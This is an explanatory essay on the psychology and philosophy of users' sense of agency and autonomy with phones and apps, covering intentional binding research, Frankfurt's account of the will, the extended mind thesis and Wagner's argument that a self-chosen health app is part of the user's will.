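# Digital applications as extensions of the self: users' sense of control, autonomy and responsibility

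## What it means to feel in control of a digital tool

People who use a phone, an app or a software assistant mostly feel that they are in control of what they do with it. Psychologists call this the sense of agency, which is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Some users also describe the device as part of themselves. Psychologists, philosophers and researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI, the study of how people use computers) disagree about how accurate the sense of agency is and whether it matters morally.

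A woman picks up her phone to check the weather, sees a message, answers it, opens another app, and puts the phone down twenty minutes later without having checked the weather. Nobody pressured her, she never felt pressured, and each tap did what she meant it to do.

For *Why Are Smartphones Disruptive?*, Heitmayer and Lahlou (2021) had 37 people in their twenties wear tiny cameras at eye level during their normal days, then watched the recordings with them and asked what had been going on. One participant described picking up the phone, probably to check the weather, forgetting why, going through the usual round of messages, email and social media, and only then remembering the forecast. Users started 89% of the 1,130 recorded interactions themselves, so notifications explain little of this behaviour. Yet the footage surprised most participants, and some could not remember reaching for the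 phone at all. All but two thought they spent too much time on it.

The woman in the weather case plainly controlled her thumb, but perhaps not how she spent the twenty minutes. *Sense of Agency* (Haggard, 2026), an encyclopedia entry by a neuroscientist who has worked on the subject for decades, gives the example of someone who clicks a button on a travel website to organise a trip abroad. That person controls a small movement and, through it, a distant goal. The woman controlled her movements too, but they stopped serving her goal. Haggard adds that few experiments have looked at actions with layers like these. In most experiments, a participant presses a button, hears a tone, and is the only possible cause of it, so the laboratory evidence is thinnest for the kind of episode that is common in everyday phone use.

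### Feeling, verdict and fact

People sometimes feel they have done something they have not, and sometimes do something without feeling responsible for the result. Haggard therefore distinguishes the sense of agency from the facts about who did what, and from anyone's judgement about those facts.

Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, draws a related line between two levels. The feeling of agency is immediate and unreflective, a "background buzz of control" that people hardly notice while they act. The judgement of agency is the considered verdict, given afterwards, that "I caused that". The two can disagree. Suppose someone alone in a room does something and gets a result they did not expect. The mismatch weakens the feeling, but there was nobody else in the room, so the person concludes that they must have caused it. Autocorrect can produce the same split: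 the wrong word in a message looks alien to the person who sent it, who nonetheless knows whose thumb pressed "send". (Haggard would reserve "sense of agency" for the experience and count the verdict as something built on top of it. Moore treats both as levels of one thing. Little hangs on this as long as the two stay distinct.)

Actual control is the degree to which outcomes depend on the user's intentions, regardless of what the user feels. A rough test is to ask whether the outcome would have changed if the user had intended something else. Many buttons at pedestrian crossings fail this test because a timer runs the lights and the button does nothing, though Moore points out that most people never notice. People can also feel less control than they have. Moore and colleagues compared spoken commands with key presses, using an indirect measure of felt agency, and found the feeling weaker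 for speech, even though a spoken command that works is under the speaker's control.

People can feel in control of a button that does nothing. According to Moore, the flexibility in their sense of control that allows this mistake also lets them take up new tools without understanding how they work. Hardly anyone knows the chain of events between tapping a key and seeing a letter appear, yet people correctly feel in control of typing.

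Self-extension, a person's experience of an object or program as part of who they are or what they can do, is different from all of these. Harkin and Kuss (2021), in *My Smartphone Is an Extension of Myself*, found it among smartphone users, whose phones gave outward form to their identity, kept them in constant contact and mediated their intimacy. The same analysis has a category for "forfeiting agency". Participants expected users to have agency over what they did with their phones, and the researchers thought this sat badly with the evidence of compulsive use. So self-extension does not bring control with it. Nor does control bring self-extension: a ticket machine can do exactly what a traveller wants without the traveller feeling it to be any part of them. (Self-extension is about experience. The extended mind thesis, on which outside objects can be literal parts of a person's mind, is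 about what minds are, and either could hold without the other.)

Autonomy, in the sense that matters most here, means acting on goals and values that one endorses on reflection. A gambler who opens a betting app, places the intended bet and hates doing it has actual control and very likely feels it, but lacks autonomy. Someone who sets up a monthly transfer into savings and forgets about it may be acting on deeply held values, yet feel nothing when the money moves. Autonomy requires some control, since a person has to set up the transfer, but not control or the feeling of it at every step.

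### Three meanings of autonomy

Much of the disagreement about apps is really a disagreement about that last word, which writers use in at least three senses.

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published an account of free will that others have since used as an account of autonomy. It begins with first-order desires, which are desires to do something. A person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves them to act. People also have second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug in order to understand the patients, without wanting to act on it. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. A person exercises freedom of the will by bringing their will into line with their second-order volitions.

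Frankfurt's distinctions between kinds of addict also apply to people who use phones. An unwilling scroller wants to keep scrolling and does, but wishes they weren't moved by that desire. A "wanton" scroller, Frankfurt's term for a creature with no second-order volitions, may feel torn between scrolling and sleeping but has no view about which desire should move them. A willing scroller is glad of the habit. On Frankfurt's account of the willing addict, such a person acts freely, because they are moved by the desire they want to be moved by, but their will is not free, because the habit would continue even if they changed their mind.

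One worry about this account is that it considers only whether a person's desires fit together, not how they came to fit. If someone comes to approve of using an app because they have used it for a year, their desires still fit together. Another worry is that second-level approval may not settle the matter, since one can always ask whether the person approves of that approval.

Psychologists often use "autonomy" in the sense of self-determination theory, Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's theory of motivation. The theory treats autonomy as a basic psychological need, alongside competence and relatedness (connection with others). People meet this need when they act out of interest or from values they have made their own, but not when they act under pressure. The theory also separates intrinsic motivation, doing something for its own sake, from extrinsic motivation, doing it for a reward or to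 avoid a penalty. *The Ethics of Digital Well-Being* (Burr, Taddeo and Floridi, 2020) applies this distinction to apps. It argues that short motivational messages and nudges (changes in the presentation of options that predictably alter choices without removing any) often work on extrinsic motives, which tends to be a short-term fix because it bypasses the intrinsic motives that keep people going. For example, someone who walks only to earn badges may well stop walking when the app stops awarding them.

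Self-determination theory distinguishes autonomy from having many options and from doing things unaided. A plan that somebody else proposed can satisfy the need for autonomy if it suits the person's values. This distinction is sensible, but it means that a designer might raise users' sense of autonomy without giving them any more choice or influence.

Autonomy can also mean freedom from domination or manipulation by other people. To manipulate someone is, roughly, to influence them in ways that bypass their own weighing of reasons. To dominate them is to have the power to interfere in their affairs at will, even if one never uses it. Burr and colleagues discuss manipulation by persuasive technologies, which learn a user's preferences and steer behaviour towards goals that someone fixed in advance, such as maximum engagement. They do not condemn all such interventions, because some nudges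 prompt people to deliberate more. People can also rely on others without being dominated by them. A person with a disability, for example, may need a lot of help to live as they choose, and that help supports their autonomy.

The three meanings can lead to different conclusions about the same user. Someone whose feed has slowly trained them to love it passes Frankfurt's test and would probably report high autonomy on a psychologist's questionnaire, but a critic of manipulation would object to the training itself. A programmer who writes a news reader for private use and can't stop checking it is an unwilling scroller in Frankfurt's sense, even though nobody manipulates or dominates them.

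### How researchers have used the words

In *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) examined what researchers in their field, human-computer interaction, mean by "agency" and "autonomy". They searched one conference and five journals for the two words, excluded papers that didn't discuss human agency or autonomy, and read the remaining 161, published between 1990 and 2022. Only 58 gave an explicit definition. In another 47, the meaning could be inferred from context, and in most of the rest it was unclear or inconsistent. Nearly all the papers treated agency and autonomy as desirable, but 57 didn't make clear why.

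Bennett and colleagues sorted the meanings they found along four lines, and a paper could count under several headings at once:

- Causing things or being oneself. In 122 papers the issue was carrying out an action and in 99 it was making a decision. Far fewer, 41, cared whether the outcome suited the user's values regardless of who brought it about, and 24 looked at how technology shapes those values to begin with.
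- Fact or feeling. 113 papers dealt with what users could materially do and 79 with what they experienced. Only 33 discussed both.
- Time. 13 papers looked at a few seconds of interaction, 113 at episodes of up to a few hours, and 77 at days, months or years of someone's life.
- Alone or with others. 50 papers stressed independence and 54 stressed how people rely on one another.

One paper that reports "more agency" might therefore be about pressing a button, and another about the daily life of someone with dementia. Almost none of the work connects the two. No paper in the collection compared users' well-being before and after using a tool, or followed it over a long period, although well-being is one of the most common reasons given for caring about agency. Bennett and colleagues also see an ethical risk in this ambiguity, because vague claims to support autonomy can hide exploitation.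 They cite a study of mobile workers whose employer gave them a say over their schedules, which led to stress, unaccounted labour and skipped toilet breaks.

The exact counts are somewhat uncertain, because one author coded all 161 papers and a second independently coded only 13. The search covered six venues and two keywords, and it ended in May 2022, months before ChatGPT brought chatbots built on large language models into wide use. But the main result, that most of these papers never specify what they mean, would hold even if a fair number of papers were miscoded.

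For felt and actual control, the line between feeling and fact matters most. Crossing the two gives four combinations, all of which occur.

| | In control | Not in control |
|---|---|---|
| Feels in control | A user types the name of a town into a weather app, reads the forecast and puts the phone away. | A device stimulates a user's muscles so that the hand responds before the user would have moved it. With a slight delay, the user feels more like the author of the response. |
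| Does not feel in control | A user who blocked a distracting website last week runs into the block today and feels shut out. | A pilot in a flight simulator hands most of the flying to the computer, and feels less in control as a result. |

The muscle experiments come from two papers in the review by Bennett and colleagues, and Moore describes the simulator study. The blocked website is the most debatable example. Bennett and colleagues found three papers that called such cases "paradoxes", since people seemed to gain agency by restricting it. In one, people with mild cognitive impairment accepted vetoes on risky websites so that they could go on browsing independently. This seems less paradoxical when control is considered over time, because these users gave up some control over the next few minutes to gain more over the following months. Whether a blocked user is in control depends on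 whether last week's intention or the present one counts as theirs, which is a question about autonomy that cannot be answered by measuring control.

The woman who forgot the weather doesn't fit neatly into a single cell. Each of her taps belongs in the top left, but the twenty minutes as a whole look more like the top right if she intended to see the forecast and get on with her day, and less so if she was happy to drift. The sense of agency also comes in degrees, which four cells can't show. And the table leaves out endorsement, so a willing and an unwilling scroller who make identical taps with identical feelings would be in the same cell.

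There are three competing views on the moral value of feeling in control. On the first, an app belongs to the user's own will if the user has chosen it well to help carry out goals they have set. On the second, the feeling of control is often an illusion, since people can have it while merely reacting to what is on the screen. On the third, an app built to serve its maker cannot count as part of its user, however much it feels that way.

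## How the feeling of control arises and how it is measured

Someone who drags a page up a phone screen feels that they are moving it. If the page slid up on its own, the movement might look the same, but they would notice at once that they weren't causing it. Psychologists have two main explanations for this difference, one based on how the body controls its movements and the other on the thoughts people have before they act.

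### Predicting one's own movements

The comparator model starts from movement. In the version that Moore describes, it works roughly like this:

1. The person has a goal, such as moving the page up, and the motor system turns it into a desired state: where the thumb should end up.
2. The motor system works out a command that should bring about that state and sends it to the muscles.
3. It also uses a copy of the command (the "efference copy") to predict where the thumb will be and what the person is about to see and feel.
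4. The thumb moves, and signals arrive from the eyes, skin and joints.
5. The motor system compares the predicted result with the actual one. If they match, the person has a feeling of agency. If they don't, the feeling goes.

The motor system also uses the copy to correct movements. Signals from the eyes and limbs arrive late, so a system that waited for them would correct its errors only after making them. By comparing the predicted state with the desired one, the motor system can adjust a movement before it goes wrong. On this model, the feeling of agency comes from a mechanism that people would need anyway to move well.

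Some of the evidence comes from touch, which people feel less strongly when they produce it themselves. This would explain why they can't tickle themselves. Other evidence comes from false feedback. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) reviews an experiment in which participants steered a cursor with a joystick. Once the cursor strayed more than 50 degrees from the path of the hand, they attributed the movement to someone else. In another experiment, participants felt agency over an event they had not produced, because it matched what they had predicted. So the comparison can lead people to disown their own actions or to claim events they didn't cause. For example, a user would presumably feel agency over a video that happened to start by itself just as their thumb landed on "play".

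The model is more convincing for a thumb on a page than for whatever an app does next. A motor system can plausibly predict how a key press will feel, but it is less obvious that it predicts which of several tones the key will produce. Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, tested this with an indirect measure of agency. Their participants scored no differently when they could predict the particular sound that would follow. (The result is only as good as the measure, which is itself in dispute.)

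### Cues that come before the action

The comparison in step 5 has to wait for a result. People also have thoughts about what they are going to do, and the psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that these thoughts produce the feeling. According to Wegner's theory of apparent mental causation, unconscious processes produce both the thought of an action and the action itself. People are aware only of the thought and then the action, and infer that one caused the other. They make this inference when three conditions hold:

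- Priority: the thought comes before the action.
- Consistency: the thought fits the action.
- Exclusivity: nothing else looks like a plausible cause.

Suppose a listener thinks of a song just before a shuffled playlist plays it. The thought comes first and matches the song, but the listener knows that shuffle also explains why the song played. The exclusivity condition therefore fails, and the match feels like a coincidence.

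In 1999 Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tried to make people feel that they had caused an event they had not caused. Each participant sat opposite a second person, who was secretly working for the experimenters. They both held a small board fixed to a computer mouse and used it to move a cursor around a screen showing small objects from an *I Spy* picture book, stopping about every half minute. The participant heard words through headphones, some of which named objects on the screen. On some trials, the accomplice heard instructions to stop the cursor on a particular object. After each stop, the participant rated how far they had intended it rather than just let it happen.

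When the accomplice forced the stop, participants gave it higher ratings if they had heard the object's name one or five seconds before it than if they had heard the name thirty seconds before or one second after. The experiment therefore varied priority and used the word to keep the thought consistent with the stop. Exclusivity was in doubt throughout because the participant and the accomplice shared one mouse.

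Participants in the "I Spy" experiment couldn't be sure who had stopped the cursor, and they used a recent thought as a clue. Wegner went much further, claiming that the feeling of having caused one's own actions is always an illusion. "I Spy" can't establish that, because a clue that misleads people in a rigged setting may be reliable in ordinary life.

Dorit Wenke, Stephen Fleming and Patrick Haggard (2010) studied a different cue, the ease of choosing what to do. Participants pressed a left or right key, either in response to an arrow or by free choice. Just beforehand, another arrow flashed too briefly for them to notice, pointing either towards or away from the key they then pressed. Each press produced a patch of colour, and participants later ranked the colours by how much control they had felt over them. They felt more control over the colours that followed when the hidden arrow had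 matched their press.

The comparator model does not easily explain this result. Each key produced one colour after an agreeing arrow and another after a conflicting one, so participants who hadn't seen the hidden arrow could predict the colour no better in one case than in the other. The two cases differed in how smoothly participants had selected the action, which psychologists call the fluency of action selection.

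Participants in the experiment by Wenke and colleagues felt more in control when a hidden arrow, which they were unaware of, had pushed them towards the key they pressed. A brightly highlighted "accept" button might have the same effect on someone deciding about cookies, although the experiment tested only arrows and coloured patches, and users can see the button. Designers who follow interface guidelines on simple choices and prompt responses supply many of the cues that contribute to a feeling of agency, whether or not anyone intends this.

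### Weighing one cue against another

Psychologists used to treat the two explanations as rivals. Moore and others now argue that people combine cues from inside the motor system with cues from outside it, and rely more on the ones that are more reliable. The standard way of writing this is a weighted average. Suppose each cue $i$ points to some value $x_i$ between 0 ("something else did it") and 1 ("I did it"), and that $\sigma_i$ measures how noisy the cue is, meaning how much its value would vary if the same event happened many times. Then the strength of felt agency is

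$A = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where $w_i = \dfrac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$.

The weights add up to 1, and a cue with half the noise of another gets four times the weight. If the cues are unbiased and their errors are independent, no other weighted average has less noise.

Suppose a user presses "send" and the app responds noticeably late. The delay doesn't match what the user's motor system predicted, so the timing cue has a low value, say 0.2. But nobody else is holding the phone and the button is labelled "send", so the situational cue has a high value, say 0.9. Timing is a precise cue on a good connection, where the app normally responds at once, but it provides very little information on a train, where delays come and go.

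| | Good connection | On the train |
|---|---|---|
| Timing cue: value and noise | 0.2, noise 0.1 | 0.2, noise 0.4 |
| Situation cue: value and noise | 0.9, noise 0.2 | 0.9, noise 0.2 |
| Weights (timing, situation) | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Felt agency | 0.34 | 0.76 |

For the good connection, the timing cue has a reliability of $1/0.1^2 = 100$ and the situation cue $1/0.2^2 = 25$. The weights are therefore 100/125 and 25/125, and felt agency is $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.34$. On the train, the button responds with the same delay, but the user feels much more like the cause of what happens because they no longer expect a quick response.

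Some evidence supports the general idea. In an experiment that Moore describes, pressing a key produced a tone either usually or only occasionally. When the tone was likely, the indirect measure showed signs of agency even on trials where no tone came, so the prediction was enough. When the tone was unlikely, those signs appeared only if it sounded. People with schizophrenia, whose motor predictions other studies have found unreliable, rely more than others on what they see when judging whether a movement is theirs. Both findings fit the theory, but neither tests the formula. Testing it would require measuring the noise in each cue separately and then predicting how strongly people would feel agency. Without such a measurement, it is too easy to explain any result afterwards by assuming that the cue with more influence was the more reliable one.

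### Asking people, and timing them

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people about it. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, had participants press a key that changed the colour of a picture, then rate how responsible they had felt for the change, from "not at all" to "a lot". Longer delays tend to lower such ratings. In one of their experiments, the average rating was about six points lower out of 100 after a 700-millisecond delay than after a 300-millisecond one, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Venskus (2026), in *Temporal Integration And Alpha Oscillatory Dynamics*, cites several other studies in which people claimed less authorship as delays grew.

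Other scales measure people's sense of control over their actions in general. The Sense of Agency Scale has 13 items, such as "I am the author of my actions" and "My actions just happen without my intention". Xu, Legaspi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring general sense of agency*, gave a Japanese version to 8,237 people and found, as earlier researchers had, that the items fall into two groups, one for feeling in charge and one for feeling moved by something else. The correlation between the groups was only −0.44, so the two feelings are not simply opposites. A scale like this might help to compare heavy and light phone users, but it wouldn't reveal much about how much control people feel when they use a particular button.

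Ratings share a more basic difficulty. People who have to answer a question about control will work out an answer, which is a judgement of agency and may not match the feeling. They may also guess what the experimenter hopes to hear. Researchers therefore wanted a measure that never mentions control, and in 2002 Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras found a candidate. When people pressed a button on purpose and a tone followed, they judged the press and the tone to be closer together than they were. This is intentional binding, and the basic score is

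binding = estimated interval − actual interval.

A negative score means that the gap seemed shorter than it was. In an experiment by Coyle (2013), in *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research*, 19 people pressed a key and heard a beep 250 milliseconds later. On average they judged the gap to be 207 milliseconds, a score of −43. (Coyle subtracts the other way round and reports +43, which can confuse anyone comparing studies.)

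Researchers get the estimate in two main ways. In the clock method, participants watch a hand sweep quickly round a small dial and report where it was when they pressed the key or, on other trials, when they heard the tone. The experimenter compares these reports with reports from trials on which the press or the tone occurred alone. If someone places the press 15 milliseconds later than when it occurs alone, and the tone 30 milliseconds earlier, the perceived gap has shrunk by 45 milliseconds. In the interval method, participants judge the gap directly, either by giving a number of milliseconds or by holding down a key for as long as they think the gap lasted.

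A raw interval estimate means little on its own, because people misjudge short intervals even when they do nothing. In *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2024), the gaps averaged 450 milliseconds. Participants estimated 336 milliseconds when they only listened to two tones, which was 114 too short. When they pressed a key and a tone followed, they estimated 287. Only the additional 49 milliseconds of underestimation could be related to acting, and only if listening to two tones is a fair comparison.

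### Whether binding measures agency

Two tones are a poor comparison for a key press followed by a tone, because someone who presses a key not only intends the press and causes the tone but also moves a finger, feels the key and knows roughly when it will go down. Any of these might make the gap between the press and the tone seem shorter, and critics of intentional binding have tried to separate their effects.

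In *Causal Binding of Actions to Their Effects* (2009), Buehner and Humphreys compared events that participants had caused with equally predictable events that followed the same delay but that they had not caused. The delay seemed shorter when participants had caused the event. An intentional action is therefore not enough to produce this binding if it doesn't appear to cause the result. Buehner's *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (2012) also reported binding when a mechanical cause replaced a person's action, which suggests that intention isn't necessary either. Perhaps people perceive causes and effects as closer together in time, whether or not the cause is their own action.

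Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional binding without intentional action*, tested this idea in virtual reality. Participants pressed a virtual button themselves, kept still and watched a virtual hand press it, or saw the button go down by itself. When the virtual hand pressed the button, a device on the participant's finger gave the same sensation of touch. A tone followed each time. Binding was equally strong whether participants pressed the button or only watched the hand do it, and weaker when the button moved alone. Yet in a follow-up experiment participants reported more agency when they pressed the button themselves. A NeuroBanter post of the same title (2019), about the team's own study, explains the binding as another reliability-weighted average, in this case of estimates of when related events happened.

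Gutzeit and colleagues first compared pressing a key with watching a picture appear and change colour. As expected, the gap seemed shorter when people acted, with scores of −149 milliseconds for pressing and −79 for watching. Their second experiment kept the action the same and changed only the feeling of control. In one condition, pressing a key turned a white picture yellow. In the other, the key press was followed by a colour change in a picture that had been changing at random all along, so people didn't feel responsible for it. The scores were −131 and −143 milliseconds, with no reliable difference. Gutzeit and colleagues calculated that the data favoured "no difference" by about seven to one, though they planned that calculation only after seeing the result.

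In Kong and colleagues' "passive" condition, the experimenter pushed the participant's finger onto the key after a warning cue, so the finger moved without the participant intending it. Kong and colleagues could not tell whether intention made a difference when the key produced a sound, but they found substantial evidence that it made none when the key switched on a light.

Defenders of the measure can answer Suzuki's experiment with *Intentional binding* (Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2024), which repeated it three times with 26 people each time. In all three attempts, participants gave shorter estimates when they pressed the button themselves than when they watched a virtual hand. The third attempt followed the original closely and even replayed each participant's own recorded hand movements.

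| Experiment | Participant presses | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, 1 | 271 ms | 335 ms, watching a virtual hand | 64 ms |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2 | 315 ms | 351 ms, watching a virtual hand | 36 ms |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, 3 | 378 ms | 410 ms, watching a virtual hand | 32 ms |
| Kong and colleagues, sound | 287 ms | 303 ms, experimenter pushes the finger | 16 ms |
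| Kong and colleagues, light | 245 ms | 238 ms, experimenter pushes the finger | −7 ms |

Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that intention drives binding after all. Their experiments don't quite support that, because participants who only watched the virtual hand lacked both the intention to press and the sensation of their own arm moving. The differences in the table are large when only one of the compared conditions includes movement, and small or absent when both do. Both sets of results make sense if moving a hand shortens the judged gap whether or not the person meant to move it.

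Suzuki's original result is then the exception, since it showed full binding without movement. Wiesing and Zimmermann first suspected that people's estimates had drifted towards the middle and hidden a real difference, but their own data didn't support this. They now wonder whether the camera that tracked participants' hands in the original study was too imprecise, but the discrepancy remains unresolved.

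*Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), the most favourable recent assessment, concludes that binding is a reliable measure of the sense of agency. In this meta-analysis of 75 studies that used the clock method, the perceived time of actions shifted modestly and that of outcomes considerably, and both shifts were larger for more voluntary actions. But pooling studies does not remove a flaw that many of them share. In older experiments, for example, people could time their own presses but could not predict when an involuntary movement would come. Kong and colleagues cite a clock study that found no difference between voluntary and involuntary movements when both were equally predictable. The meta-analysis also found that the outcome shift depended on whether people saw or heard the outcome, whether it was pleasant, and how long it took to arrive, so a change in measured binding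 could have several causes.

Researchers in 2026 have been more cautious. Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2026), in *Method matters*, ran the interval method online and found different and often opposing patterns depending on whether participants typed their estimate of the gap or tapped it out. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a review from the same year, describes binding as an incomplete proxy for the sense of agency. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite an earlier study in which people's scores on the clock and interval methods did not correlate, as they should if both methods were good measures of the same feeling.

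Binding seems to depend heavily on whether people think one event caused another, and on what they can sense and predict about the two events. Intention probably adds little, if anything. A binding score by itself is weak evidence that a person felt in control.

### What this means for studying apps

Binding is suited to studying taps and clicks in software because it works over fractions of a second and doesn't require users to think about control. A researcher could keep the tap, the screen and the delay the same and tell only half the participants that an algorithm might have chosen the result. Limerick and colleagues describe a similar experiment, in which people showed less binding for their own actions when they believed someone else had caused the outcome. Combined with ratings, a difference in binding between the two groups would be meaningful evidence about their sense of control.

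Most comparisons that designers care about are harder to interpret. Adding a click sound or a vibration, or making a button respond sooner, changes what people sense and predict, which could alter binding even if they felt no more in control. Researchers have published binding results for a range of computer interfaces, and each needs checking for this problem. Online testing can also produce unreliable data. Silver and colleagues excluded 74 of the 210 people in their first experiment, mostly for answers that suggested they weren't doing the task properly, even though the experiment was limited to laptops and desktop computers.

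Binding is also a poor measure of an individual user's sense of agency. According to the conference abstract *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, the perceived time of either the action or the outcome shifted in the wrong direction for 15 of 35 people in one dataset and 11 of 20 in another, although the group averages looked normal. An app that used binding to monitor its user's sense of agency would therefore often be wrong.

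*Intentional binding decreases during learning* finds that binding weakens as people learn, whereas people who perform better generally report more agency. An expert might therefore score lower than a novice on binding but higher on a questionnaire, even when both use the same app.

The evidence on choice is also mixed. *Choice effects on temporal binding of action and outcomes* notes that some studies find weaker binding when people have fewer options, while others don't. No score for a single tap would show whether a person is scrolling willingly.

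## The view that a well-chosen app is part of the user's own will

Someone in a work cafeteria is about to order fish and chips when a health app on their phone recommends the salad. The app has compared the menu with their health data and with everything they have eaten since they installed it. Choosing the salad earns them green leaves, which count as points in a year-long competition with friends, and the winner gets a holiday paid for by the others. If they have the fish and chips, the app takes back yesterday's leaves and notifies their friends.

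In *Doing away with the agential bias* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2019), the philosopher Wagner asks whether the person or the app has chosen lunch, and expects the example to make most readers uneasy. Wagner argues that an app that helps users carry out goals they have set is a "volitional aid", which belongs to the user's will in roughly the way that a resolution does. The argument relies on an older claim about where a person's mind ends, which Wagner tries to apply to self-control.

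### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, begin with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on screen, which takes about a third of that, including the time needed to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, and not only to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as quickly as the computer does. They ask why, if the implant's rotation is part of the player's thinking, the computer's isn't. The obvious difference is that the implant is inside the skull, but whether that matters is the question in dispute.

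They generalise this into what philosophers now call the parity principle. Something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that people would readily call thinking had it happened inside the head.

Beliefs are a harder case than rotating shapes. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, wants to see it too, so he looks up the address in a notebook he takes everywhere and walks there. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have gone there.

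One could say instead that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers find this needlessly complicated, since it adds a step about the notebook to every explanation of Otto's behaviour, and nobody explains Inga's behaviour by her beliefs about her memory.

They don't think that every useful object is part of someone's mind. The notebook has four features that make it a good candidate:

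- Reliance: Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- Ready access: he can get at the information easily.
- Trust: he automatically accepts what he reads there.
- Past endorsement: he wrote each entry because he had accepted it.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, because people might acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. The other features only have to hold most of the time. Otto can't use his notebook in the shower, just as Inga can't use her memory when she is asleep. For most people, at least in 1998, the internet would lack several of these features, but files on someone's own computer might qualify, and so might other people. A waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals could hold some of that customer's beliefs, and perhaps even a desire. This is Clark and Chalmers' closest example to the lunch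 app.

### Willpower outside the head

Heath and Anderson (2009), in *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, apply the same idea to self-control. Most people can't hold all the intermediate results of 43 times 87 in memory, so they use paper. According to Heath and Anderson, willpower is limited too, and people deal with this in much the same way, by arranging their surroundings so that they need less of it.

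To describe what goes wrong without such help, Heath and Anderson use a model called hyperbolic discounting. In its usual form, the present value of a reward is

$V = \dfrac{A}{1 + kD}$,

where $A$ is the size of the reward, $D$ is the delay before it arrives and $k$ is how steeply the person discounts delays. Suppose that fish and chips are worth 30 at the moment of eating, and that the salad brings a health benefit worth 100 nine days later. (The numbers are invented, and real health benefits take much longer.) With $k = 1$ per day, the values are as follows.

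| | Ten days before lunch | At lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and chips | 30/11 = 2.7 | 30/1 = 30 |
| Salad | 100/20 = 5 | 100/10 = 10 |

In one example, a person choosing ten days ahead prefers salad to fish and chips. At the counter they prefer the fish and chips, although neither meal has changed, and they will probably regret the choice later. If rewards lost the same percentage of their value with each day of delay, their preference would never reverse.

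In this model, the person at the counter is doing what they most want to do at that moment. Reminding them that they will regret it may therefore achieve little, and arranging things differently beforehand would be more useful. Heath and Anderson describe three ways to do this. "Triggers" set off a routine, such as running shoes left in front of the coffee maker. "Chutes" make a good action easier, such as laying out the running clothes too. "Ladders" make a bad one harder, such as a program that blocks the web during working hours. People also enlist each other. Couples may give one another a "license to nag", and many people meet deadlines they know are artificial.

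Heath and Anderson call this distributed willpower, and suspect that much of what looks like strong willpower comes from arranging one's surroundings well. They point out that students in their first two years of college procrastinate far more than the general public, but that this doesn't reliably predict how they will work in other settings. That makes sense if the students procrastinate because they have lost their usual supports, such as parents and a regular place to study, rather than because they are weak-willed.

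The lunch app combines several of these devices, with the message as a trigger, the loss of leaves as a small ladder, and friends to do the nagging. But Heath and Anderson also think that nobody chose some of the best supports, such as early closing in British pubs or television stations that used to stop broadcasting around midnight. They recognise that this could seem to justify paternalism, and they leave open how to balance it against freedom. Wagner's claim is narrower because it covers only supports that people have adopted for their own purposes.

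### One agent or two

Critics of persuasive health apps often call them paternalistic. Wagner takes a definition from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, on which X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing Z when three conditions hold:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. Y has not consented.
3. X does Z only because X thinks it will make Y better off, or otherwise serve Y's interests or values.

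A parent who takes the car keys from a drunk grown-up child meets all three. Wagner's argument that a health app need not do so goes roughly like this:

1. In paternalism, one agent imposes its will on another for the other's good. Dworkin does not state that X and Y must be different agents, but Wagner thinks the conditions imply it.
2. A health app could bring in a second agent by carrying out the wishes of someone else, such as its designer or an insurance company.
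3. If the user set the goal and chose the app to pursue it, the app carries out the user's wishes.
4. Things outside the body can be parts of a person's mind and will, and an app that helps its user in this way is a good candidate.
5. When such an app prompts its user, then, no other agent is acting on them.
6. The prompt therefore imposes no foreign will, and it may increase the user's autonomy by helping them do what they had decided to do.

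Step 3 excludes many apps. Wagner accepts, for example, that an app might well be paternalistic if an insurer commissioned it to cut costs by getting policyholders to stop smoking. Conflicts of interest between makers and users raise further problems for the view. *Behavior change beyond intervention* reports that B. J. Fogg, who founded the study of persuasive technology, drew a similar distinction between intentions to persuade that come from the designer, from the surroundings and from the user. Wagner's argument fits cases where the intention is the user's, but Fogg recommended that researchers concentrate on designers' intentions, and they largely have.

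Wagner also qualifies step 1. People can act paternalistically towards themselves, like Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. So even if only one agent is involved, the app may interfere with what its user wants at the time. Wagner has to show that this interference is compatible with autonomy, and tries to do so by distinguishing between small and large decisions, as described below.

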